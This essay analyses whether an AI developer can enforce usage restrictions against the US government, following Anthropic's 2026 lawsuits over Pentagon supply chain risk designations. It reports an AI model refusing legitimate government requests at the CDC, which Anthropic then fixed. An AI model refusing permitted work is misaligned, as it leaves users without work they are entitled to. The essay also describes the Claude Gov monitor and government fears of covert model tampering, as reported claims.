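# Can an AI developer enforce its usage restrictions against the government?

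## What a developer's limits are, and how they came before the courts

Companies that build large AI models limit what their customers may do with them. They set some limits while training the model, enforce others with software that monitors the model in use, and write the rest into contracts. A *usage restriction*, commonly called a "guardrail", is a developer's rule against a specified use of its model, usually a contract term. A private customer who dislikes such a rule can argue or buy elsewhere. A government can too, but it also makes laws, commands armed forces and can punish a supplier in ways no private customer can. Can a developer hold the government to its limits, or do those limits intrude on decisions about defence and public safety that belong to the state?

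The question reached the US courts in 2026. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) use its Claude models on condition that the department not use them for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself, or for mass surveillance of Americans. Court papers call the department the Department of War, a name it has also used since September 2025. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions, and when Anthropic refused, it used two different laws to exclude the company as a security risk. A federal trial court in San Francisco (the California court) struck down one exclusion in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other in September.

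### Three layers of limits

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the most useful description of the limits. It relies largely on undisputed facts and divides the protections on the commercial version of Claude into three layers.

Developers first set limits through training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which AI researchers call alignment. According to the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to conform to a written "constitution" of general principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. These limits are part of the model, so every copy has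 them.

Real-time safeguards work from outside the model. They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful while it is happening, and in some instances they intervene.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, customers promise not to use Claude for certain applications that Anthropic believes the model is not ready for.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor than the commercial product. It records a risk score for each user prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or change the model's behavior. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.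 The California court is less exact about training. Judge Lin writes that "some of" the three layers also exist on Claude Gov, but she gives details only for the monitor and the policy.

The Pentagon's usage policy always contained the two prohibitions that later caused the dispute, but they were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. According to evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, once a copy of Claude runs on Pentagon systems, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the copy or switch it off. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before it is used. If an analyst fed Claude Gov the phone records of an entire American city, that might well breach the contract, but Anthropic would find out only if someone else told it.

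The two courts emphasized different layers of restriction. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The California court discusses one incident of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. These accounts are compatible, because a limit can exist only as a written term while training separately makes the same model reluctant to do related things. Deleting the term would not change the training. This is why the government could tell the courts that it worried about undisclosed guardrails inside the product, as the law and national security publication Lawfare reports, even though the two limits in dispute were disclosed.

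### From a contract to two lawsuits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic clearance to support top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The two prohibitions were in force throughout. According to the California court, the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk in those years.

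In autumn 2025 the parties began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. From 4 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

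Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to give priority to orders for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

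The government responded the next day on social media. President Donald Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours, other agencies, including the State Department, began ending their use of Claude.

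The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier because its products could be used to harm government systems, and Hegseth made two of them:

- Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) grew out of a 2010 law. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding forces.
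- Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) belongs to a procurement security law of 2018. It covers similar acts, and also manipulation more generally, by "any person". An agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but may postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires it.

In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) says it received the Section 4713 determination itself on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth made it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a public litigation database, Anthropic was still the only American company with such a designation in September 2026.

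On 9 March Anthropic sued twice. It had little choice but to bring separate cases. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company contesting an exclusion under the 2018 law must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February in the California court.

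### The rulings so far

Judge Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the announcements and the Section 3252 designation while the case proceeds. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The appeal was then paused pending the outcome in Washington.

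On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's declaration stayed in place while the California injunction still blocked the broader government ban. Both remained in effect over the following months.

The final rulings came a month apart. On 27 August Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, which decides a case without trial when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, failed to give it a fair hearing beforehand, and breached both Section 3252 and the general law on how agencies must act. She set the designation aside and barred the agencies concerned from carrying out the president's order. Anthropic lost its argument that the president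 had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action or no action at all.

The Pentagon showed no sign of softening. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a security risk and had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

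These decisions concern different designations under different statutes, so they are partly compatible. They conflict more directly on the constitutional claims, because both courts considered whether the Pentagon had punished speech and whether it had treated the company fairly, and they reached opposite answers. Neither court binds the other, because a federal appeals court's rulings bind trial courts only in its own circuit, and San Francisco is in the Ninth Circuit.

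On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by all the court's active judges (*en banc*). In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complained that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

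The status of the California case is less clear. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment. Clearinghouse's October summary describes the Ninth Circuit case that began with the March injunction as ongoing, and mentions neither a separate appeal of the August judgment nor a settlement. As of November, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its supply chain under Section 4713, but the August judgment barred it from using the Section 3252 designation to do so.

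### Four things "a right against the state" can mean

People who argue about whether Anthropic has a "right" to its limits can mean different things, because the word covers several legal relations. Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, distinguished them in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) by asking what position each right puts the other party in. If I have a *claim*, you have a duty to me. If I have a *privilege* (most writers now say *liberty*), I have no duty to do otherwise, and you need not help me. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, as a valid order does when it creates a duty to obey. An *immunity* protects me from someone else's power, so they cannot change my legal position in that respect, even if they claim to.

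A developer might offer a defence department a model for sorting satellite images, on the condition that the department does not use it to choose targets.

A developer's **freedom to refuse a sale** is a liberty. If the department wants the targeting term removed, the developer may decline to sign and owes the department nothing.

A developer can claim that a government customer must obey its usage terms only after a sale, once the customer has accepted them. If the department signs a contract that bars using the model for targeting, it owes the developer a duty not to use it that way.

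**Protection from punishment for refusing** is mainly an immunity, because the department has no valid power to penalize the developer by barring it from unrelated government work. The department may still buy from a rival when the talks fail.

**Protection from being ordered to supply without limits** is also an immunity, but against a different power. The department cannot compel the developer to supply the model without the targeting term.

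A developer can have some of these and lack others. The liberty to refuse is especially fragile on its own, because if a statute gives the president power to order the sale, one valid order turns the liberty into a duty. A developer fully protected from punishment may still never win a contract, because that protection does not require the government to buy from it.

The lawsuits are mostly about the government's punishment of Anthropic. Nobody seriously contested the freedom to refuse a contract. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Anthropic says, according to Newsday, that neither suit seeks to force the government to contract with it. None of the five counts in the California complaint is for breach of contract, so that case has not tested whether the government must obey Anthropic's usage restrictions. The power to compel supply came up only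 when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He chose to exclude Anthropic instead, and its suits challenge that exclusion.

### Free speech and deference to the executive

Much of the litigation depends on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic does not violate it by prohibiting some uses of Claude or training the model to decline certain requests, even when the user is a government official. The government may not punish a company for protected speech, and it generally may not force a company to express a message. It is less clear whether refusing a contract term counts as speech. The Pentagon told the California court that it does not.

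A company that sues over a security decision also faces judicial *deference*, which means that judges give weight to the executive's judgment even where they might have judged differently. Courts usually defend deference on the grounds that officials know more about threats, hold secret information and answer politically for their mistakes. Judges defer most readily to predictions, such as that a supplier might tamper with its product in wartime. They have much less reason to defer on what the Constitution means. The California court relied on the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* for the rule that courts cannot simply adopt the government's reading of the First Amendment.

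Both courts accepted deference in principle but applied it very differently. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the D.C. Circuit majority treated assessing a new technology's risks as part of the secretary's job. Judge Lin agreed that the government was owed deference on national security but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

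## The case that the state must decide how it uses AI in defence

The case for deferring to officials on security rests on a political claim much older than AI, that a democracy should leave decisions about force to people whom voters can remove, and that a company selling to the armed forces should have no part in them. President Trump wrote on 27 February that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth complained the same afternoon of "unelected tech executives", in posts that the California court reproduced. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN, 2026).

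The main advocate of this view outside government is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

The argument starts from accountability. If a strike kills the wrong people, Congress can question the defence secretary and voters can punish the president who appointed him. Voters cannot punish Anthropic's chief executive in this way, even if one of his usage rules leaves a unit without a tool it needs.

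Hegseth demanded that the Pentagon have access "for every LAWFUL purpose", so whatever the law forbids would stay forbidden. In the 2 March memorandum giving the reasons for the Section 3252 designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

On this view, a developer that adds limits beyond those in law is making a public decision privately. Suppose Congress has not banned a certain autonomous weapon and the president wants to use it. If the only model good enough to run it comes with a term against such weapons, the company's policy team has in effect decided that the weapon can't be used. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected that operational control in national defence "can't rest with a private permission structure".

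The last step in the argument is that the government comes to depend on the model. As analysts build their work around it, removing it becomes slow and expensive, and a term that looked harmless at signing can matter a great deal in an unforeseen war. O'Neill, the institute's chief legal affairs officer, argued that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security operations, the government may treat its conditions as a supply chain concern. Her colleague Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology may create an operational risk without intending sabotage. This is the most careful version of the position because it does not assume that Anthropic is an enemy.

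### The January memorandum

Hegseth had made this view purchasing policy seven weeks before he moved against Anthropic. His memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, includes the order on "any lawful use" clauses in a section headed in part "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also wrote in the memorandum that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a line the D.C. Circuit quoted in April.

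The clause governs what a supplier signs, and the other instruction governs which products the department should use. Both cover every supplier, which helps the government's case because a uniform requirement looks less like punishment of one critic. However, the words "may limit" are very broad, so a supplier could fail the test over a use that the Pentagon has no plans for.

### Is a usage restriction a veto?

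Hegseth described Anthropic's limits as a "veto". According to the California court, he told the company on 24 February that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Three days later he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The obvious reply is that a term known before signing is not a veto, which blocks a decision after someone else has made it. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two prohibitions for two years. In Hohfeld's terms, the company had a claim that its customer keep a promise, not a power to cancel an order. Amodei made much the same point when he refused Hegseth's demand, writing that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". He had also repeatedly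 offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor.

This seems right but incomplete, because the terms need interpreting. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" will not settle in every case how much human involvement takes a weapon outside the category, and whoever interprets it during an operation has something close to a veto. Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, but a contractor afraid of breaching the terms might hold back anyway.

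Dependence also weakens the reply that the government accepted the terms and can choose another supplier. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A customer that needs six months to leave cannot quickly switch when a supplier refuses a use, and it helps little that an official read the terms years earlier.

Still, by Hegseth's own account the Pentagon had other vendors. A buyer can prepare for a difficult exit by keeping a second supplier or writing a transition period into the contract. Dependence is therefore a good reason to settle the terms before building a model into operations, as the January memorandum requires for new contracts. It is a weaker reason to call the terms a seizure of power, since the Pentagon had already accepted them.

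### How the D.C. Circuit weighed the harms

The argument from dependence first succeeded on 8 April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. A court considering such a stay asks whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later ruling can repair, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The three judges did not rule on whether the applicant was likely to win, calling the issues "novel and difficult", and based their decision on the harms.

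The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover from the government, but they questioned how much. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. There was also some evidence that the refusal had been good for business, because he had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that it was second in the app store. The judges treated the constitutional injuries as mainly financial too, because Anthropic had not shown that the government's actions were chilling its speech during the case.

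The judges weighed this against the effect on the armed forces, which a stay would force to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. The conflict was with Iran, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that humans made the final decisions in it. The judges noted that Anthropic had ruled out uses that Hegseth considered essential, and that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates to Claude. They also mentioned a recent disagreement about military operations and the collapse in relations, with Amodei calling the department's statements "straight up lies".

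Part of this reasoning is open to doubt. Suspending a designation does not by itself require the Pentagon to buy anything, and the California injunction, already in force, expressly left it free to change suppliers. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for months. The judges' concern is more persuasive for contractors, who might have continued building Claude into defence work during the case.

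The order decided little beyond which side should bear the burden while the case continued. The judges called Anthropic's challenges "substantial", sped up the case, and told both sides to explain whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery.

### The incidents offered as proof

The government pointed to past conduct as evidence of what Anthropic might do. Its most serious allegation, in Michael's memorandum, was that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The memorandum did not say when, but in a declaration of 24 March, which the California court examined, Michael said he meant a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon there that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals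 came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" how the department ran operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policies themselves.

If Michael described the meeting accurately, it is the best evidence for calling the company's power a "veto", because a company that grants exceptions by telephone is deciding case by case. But such exceptions would have given a commander more freedom than the policy already in force, which prohibited the use, though less than an "any lawful use" clause.

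Michael also alleged that during active military operations Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the contract clearly permitted. He later traced this to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a vendor of operational support software. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the government does not dispute that he did. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought the job was wrong or illegal. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

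The D.C. Circuit majority took what appears to be the same episode much more seriously. Judge Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". One comment to a third party is weak evidence that a company means to interfere, but it is better evidence that open-ended terms cause trouble. During an operation, a vendor heard that the developer might object, and the Pentagon then had to find out whether it would. Amodei's answer should have removed the doubt about that operation, but perhaps not about future ones.

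In the remaining incident, the commercial Claude model did refuse prompts from users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government repeatedly cited these refusals in its California briefs, and Anthropic answered that it had acted promptly to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit majority nonetheless counted refused government tasks among its grounds for finding a risk. Such refusals show that built-in limits can block legitimate work, but they have little to do with the two contract terms in dispute, because deleting those terms would not retrain the model.

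None of this is evidence of sabotage, and the government's lawyers came to rely on how hard sabotage is to rule out. They told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But that is true of every large model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other. The difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the May hearing in Washington.

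### How far the argument reaches

If elected officials answer for the use of force, they must be able to choose tools they can rely on. Hardly anyone disagrees. Judge Lin called the Pentagon's freedom to pick its AI vendor undisputed, and Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a department that distrusts Claude could simply stop doing business with the company. This makes the January memorandum easy to defend as a rule about what to buy.

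Excluding Anthropic from all defence work needs more justification. A term against autonomous weapons is a reason to keep Claude out of weapons, and perhaps out of any system that may later feed one, but not a good reason to keep it from summarising maintenance manuals. Distrust could justify a wider exclusion, since a supplier that might tamper with one system might tamper with others, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a veto. In a California filing, the government expressed concern that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing the clause that Hegseth demanded.

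Both exclusion laws also require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin found nothing in the Section 3252 record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. Swingle's explanation in the Section 4713 case was that the Pentagon had to act quickly. That is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out, or with Michael's email telling Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designations, that the two sides were "very close". A court can still defer to the secretary despite a gap like this. In May, Judges Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

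The argument does not support Hegseth's first announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A contractor that uses Claude to serve a hospital, for example, does not take any decision away from the commander-in-chief.

O'Neill came close to saying that the state could go further and override the limits. She wrote that a company which markets itself as indispensable "cannot then claim the right to decide" when the country may use its technology in its own defence. Yet Thayer, writing for the same institute four months later, accepted that a company may decline the government's business. These positions are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic may refuse to sell at all, the armed forces already depend on its consent, and a sale with two exceptions leaves them with more than no sale would. Their dependence on a supplier makes a refusal halfway through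 a war worse than one at the start, but it does not entitle officials to act without the supplier's consent. Anyone who thinks consent should not count in wartime would need a statute that removes the requirement, and Hegseth's candidate was the Defense Production Act.

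## The case that a developer may set limits the state must respect

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that Anthropic could have refused to sell to the Pentagon at all. Its defenders also claim that a company may sell with conditions, and that a government that dislikes them should buy elsewhere and leave the company alone. They offer four grounds, often without distinguishing them. The first is that a developer knows better than its customers where its model fails. The second is that AI turns lawful data collection into a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. The third is that people who build a technology may refuse, on conscience, to supply it for some uses. The fourth is that a seller may ordinarily choose its own terms. Each ground supports different limits, for different lengths of time.

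### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei defended the two limits differently. He explained them to the Pentagon in emails over the winter and then publicly on 26 February.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of the current technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and said that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians. His emails to the Pentagon had given the same reason, according to the California court. He had also offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

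The surveillance limit rests more on a gap in the law. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values." He said that where such surveillance is now legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's whole life. In the emails he also raised a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

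This is why a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he told Michael that US law does permit domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Michael called the guardrails "just not workable".

Amodei also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it may choose contractors closer to its own views. He offered to help it move to another supplier and to keep Anthropic's models available, on the terms the company had proposed, for as long as the move took. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". So Anthropic wants to be able to insist on its limits and lose the contract without further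 penalty, which is much less than a right to have those limits accepted.

### What each ground can support

The argument from reliability is the easiest to defend, but it is also the one that better models would most easily weaken. A developer sees its model fail across thousands of customers and tasks, while a defence department sees only the failures in its own use. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, comparing the model's answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human responses. But the government itself complains that such models are too opaque to evaluate, which is a reason to listen to the developer.

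Still, Anthropic knows its model but has no special knowledge of combat. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative, which may be an exhausted soldier with seconds to decide. Anthropic's knowledge of the model justifies a warning, and probably a refusal to supply a product it believes will kill the wrong people. It doesn't justify a permanent ban, and the offer of joint research suggests that Amodei did not intend one.

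The argument for limiting surveillance depends on what AI can do with data the government already has or can buy. An intelligence analyst might buy phone locations from one broker and browsing records from another, then add membership lists published online. Each purchase may be lawful, and the records reveal little until someone matches them to one person. For most of history, doing that for a whole population took too many people. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans in this way "used to be computationally impractical".

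An article in the magazine The Argument distinguished surveillance, which tracks what people do, from spying, which works out what they think and intend. States have long been able to collect more than they could interpret, so the effort interpretation required protected people even where the law did not. Just Security, a law and policy publication, traced part of the problem to the period before Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Until then, most of the debate had been about access to what people said, not about the numbers they called and when.

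If this is right, the fact that a use is lawful is a poor guide to whether Congress would allow it, because Congress never considered the question. A developer can reasonably decline to supply the missing capability until Congress does. If legislators specifically considered AI analysis of purchased data and approved it, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse.

Conscience could be a reason for a developer's limits that doesn't depend on the state of the technology or the law. Anthropic, a public-benefit corporation legally set up to benefit the public as well as make money, told the California court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". An individual engineer's refusal is fairly easy to respect because the employer can give the work to someone else, but a company's refusal withdraws the whole product. It is also harder to say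 whose conscience a company has. Anthropic's founders may be sincere, but the company also names Google and Amazon's cloud business as holders of at least 10% of its stock.

A seller's freedom to choose its terms avoids these difficulties because the seller needs no good reason for them. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so the Pentagon was getting roughly the same terms as everyone else, with fewer restrictions. Of the four grounds, this freedom is the most widely accepted, but it gives the developer the least because the government is equally free to refuse those terms or stop buying.

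### How far the outside supporters go

The outside briefs supporting Anthropic agree that the Pentagon acted unlawfully. They disagree about whether the limits themselves deserve protection.

Free speech groups make the most ambitious argument. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, or FIRE (2026), filed a brief in the California case with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organisations. Like most of Anthropic's supporters, they alleged retaliation, but they first argued that the company's choices about what Claude will and won't produce are protected expression. On that theory, the government violated the Constitution by demanding that Anthropic remove its safeguards, even before it punished the company for refusing.

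The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, focused on one of the two limits, the one on domestic surveillance. Their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and argued that Anthropic's advocacy for surveillance guardrails is important. The ACLU presented the brief as a warning about "forcing AI companies to deploy their tools for mass domestic surveillance". That argument goes beyond objecting to the penalty, since it defends the freedom to refuse a particular use, but it does not establish a general right to set limits.

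The technology trade associations were worried mainly about their members' contracts. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four associations objected that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. They wrote that if an agency can do that while skipping the required steps, "the procurement framework Congress built protects no one", and companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. This objection would apply equally to a dispute over price. The associations also said, more cautiously, that the Pentagon may have violated the First Amendment by compelling Anthropic to alter an "expressive product".

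The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, explicitly denied that a vendor has any right to the government's business. It told the D.C. Circuit that an agency choosing a product "necessarily must" consider the ethical boundaries a vendor places on it, and that the Pentagon could have ended its own contract with Anthropic over them. It objected to the campaign against Anthropic across the rest of the government, on contracts unrelated to the disagreement. This is the clearest case of a supporter opposing the punishment without arguing that the buyer must accept the limits.

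Several other groups backed Anthropic in March, when it was asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed together. Separate filings came from former senior national security officials, Catholic moral theologians and ethicists, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities. Backing the request meant opposing the designation, which people can do without believing that a supplier may dictate how the armed forces use its product. Still, the filings show that some people who have run the armed services do not think the Pentagon needed this power. The OpenAI employees also sided with a competitor whose exclusion stood to benefit their own employer.

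### Private power without public accountability

Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported. The objection applies even if Anthropic's limits are good, and it applies to civilian uses as well as war. The people who write a usage policy are unelected. They don't have to publish their reasons or hear from those affected, and no court reviews whether the rules are sensible. If government agencies do much of their work through a few companies' models, those companies' terms could act much like regulations.

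Platformer, a technology newsletter, replied that essentially no federal laws govern military AI, so "all lawful use" permits almost anything. That is a fair criticism of the Pentagon's clause, but it doesn't show that a company should supply the missing rules. Perhaps neither side can claim much of a mandate, since Congress's silence doesn't show that it wanted the Pentagon to have these uses, and Congress didn't ask Anthropic to prevent them.

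Elections are also a weaker check on surveillance than on most uses of force, because voters cannot punish a president for monitoring they never discover. FIRE and its co-signers cited the Senate's 1976 report on intelligence agencies and Americans' rights, which followed press reports of a huge secret CIA operation against antiwar activists. A developer that refuses in public tells voters what their government has asked for. Anthropic could disclose such a request, but it would probably miss an abuse because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

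The seriousness of the objection depends largely on whether the government can buy from another developer. According to Hegseth it could, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A company exercises rather little power when it refuses a customer who can buy from a competitor. But according to Anthropic, Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model, and limits on the best product constrain a buyer more than limits on an average one. If every leading developer adopted the same two limits, they would together be setting national policy, and the reply that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere would fail.

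### Principle or marketing

Michael dismissed Anthropic's public statements as "brand-building". This has some support, because a company competing for customers and staff gains from a reputation for principle, and Amodei had noticed the good publicity. Anthropic's willingness to drop its other restrictions also suggests it can be flexible when a large customer asks.

But Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement by refusing, and it gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Amodei says it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that is the company's own figure. A former general quoted in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) thought the company was "not trying to play cute". The Pentagon's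 side also had a commercial interest, since Michael held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's motive matters less than either side suggests. If Claude misidentifies targets, it does so whether Anthropic discloses this out of principle or to sell subscriptions. The gap in surveillance law also exists regardless of motive, and a seller may choose its terms for profit. Only the argument from conscience depends on Anthropic's sincerity, which is a good reason not to rest the whole case on it.

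### A limit that serves a bad cause

Most people who sympathise with Anthropic's limits probably agree with them. A right to set limits would also protect developers they think are wrong.

Suppose an AI company's founders believe that government disaster relief makes people dependent, and their usage policy bars using the model to distribute public aid. An emergency agency buys the model to forecast storms and accepts this restriction. A hurricane then floods a coastal city, and the agency wants to use the model to plan routes for trucks carrying water. Grocery chains use the same model for their deliveries every day.

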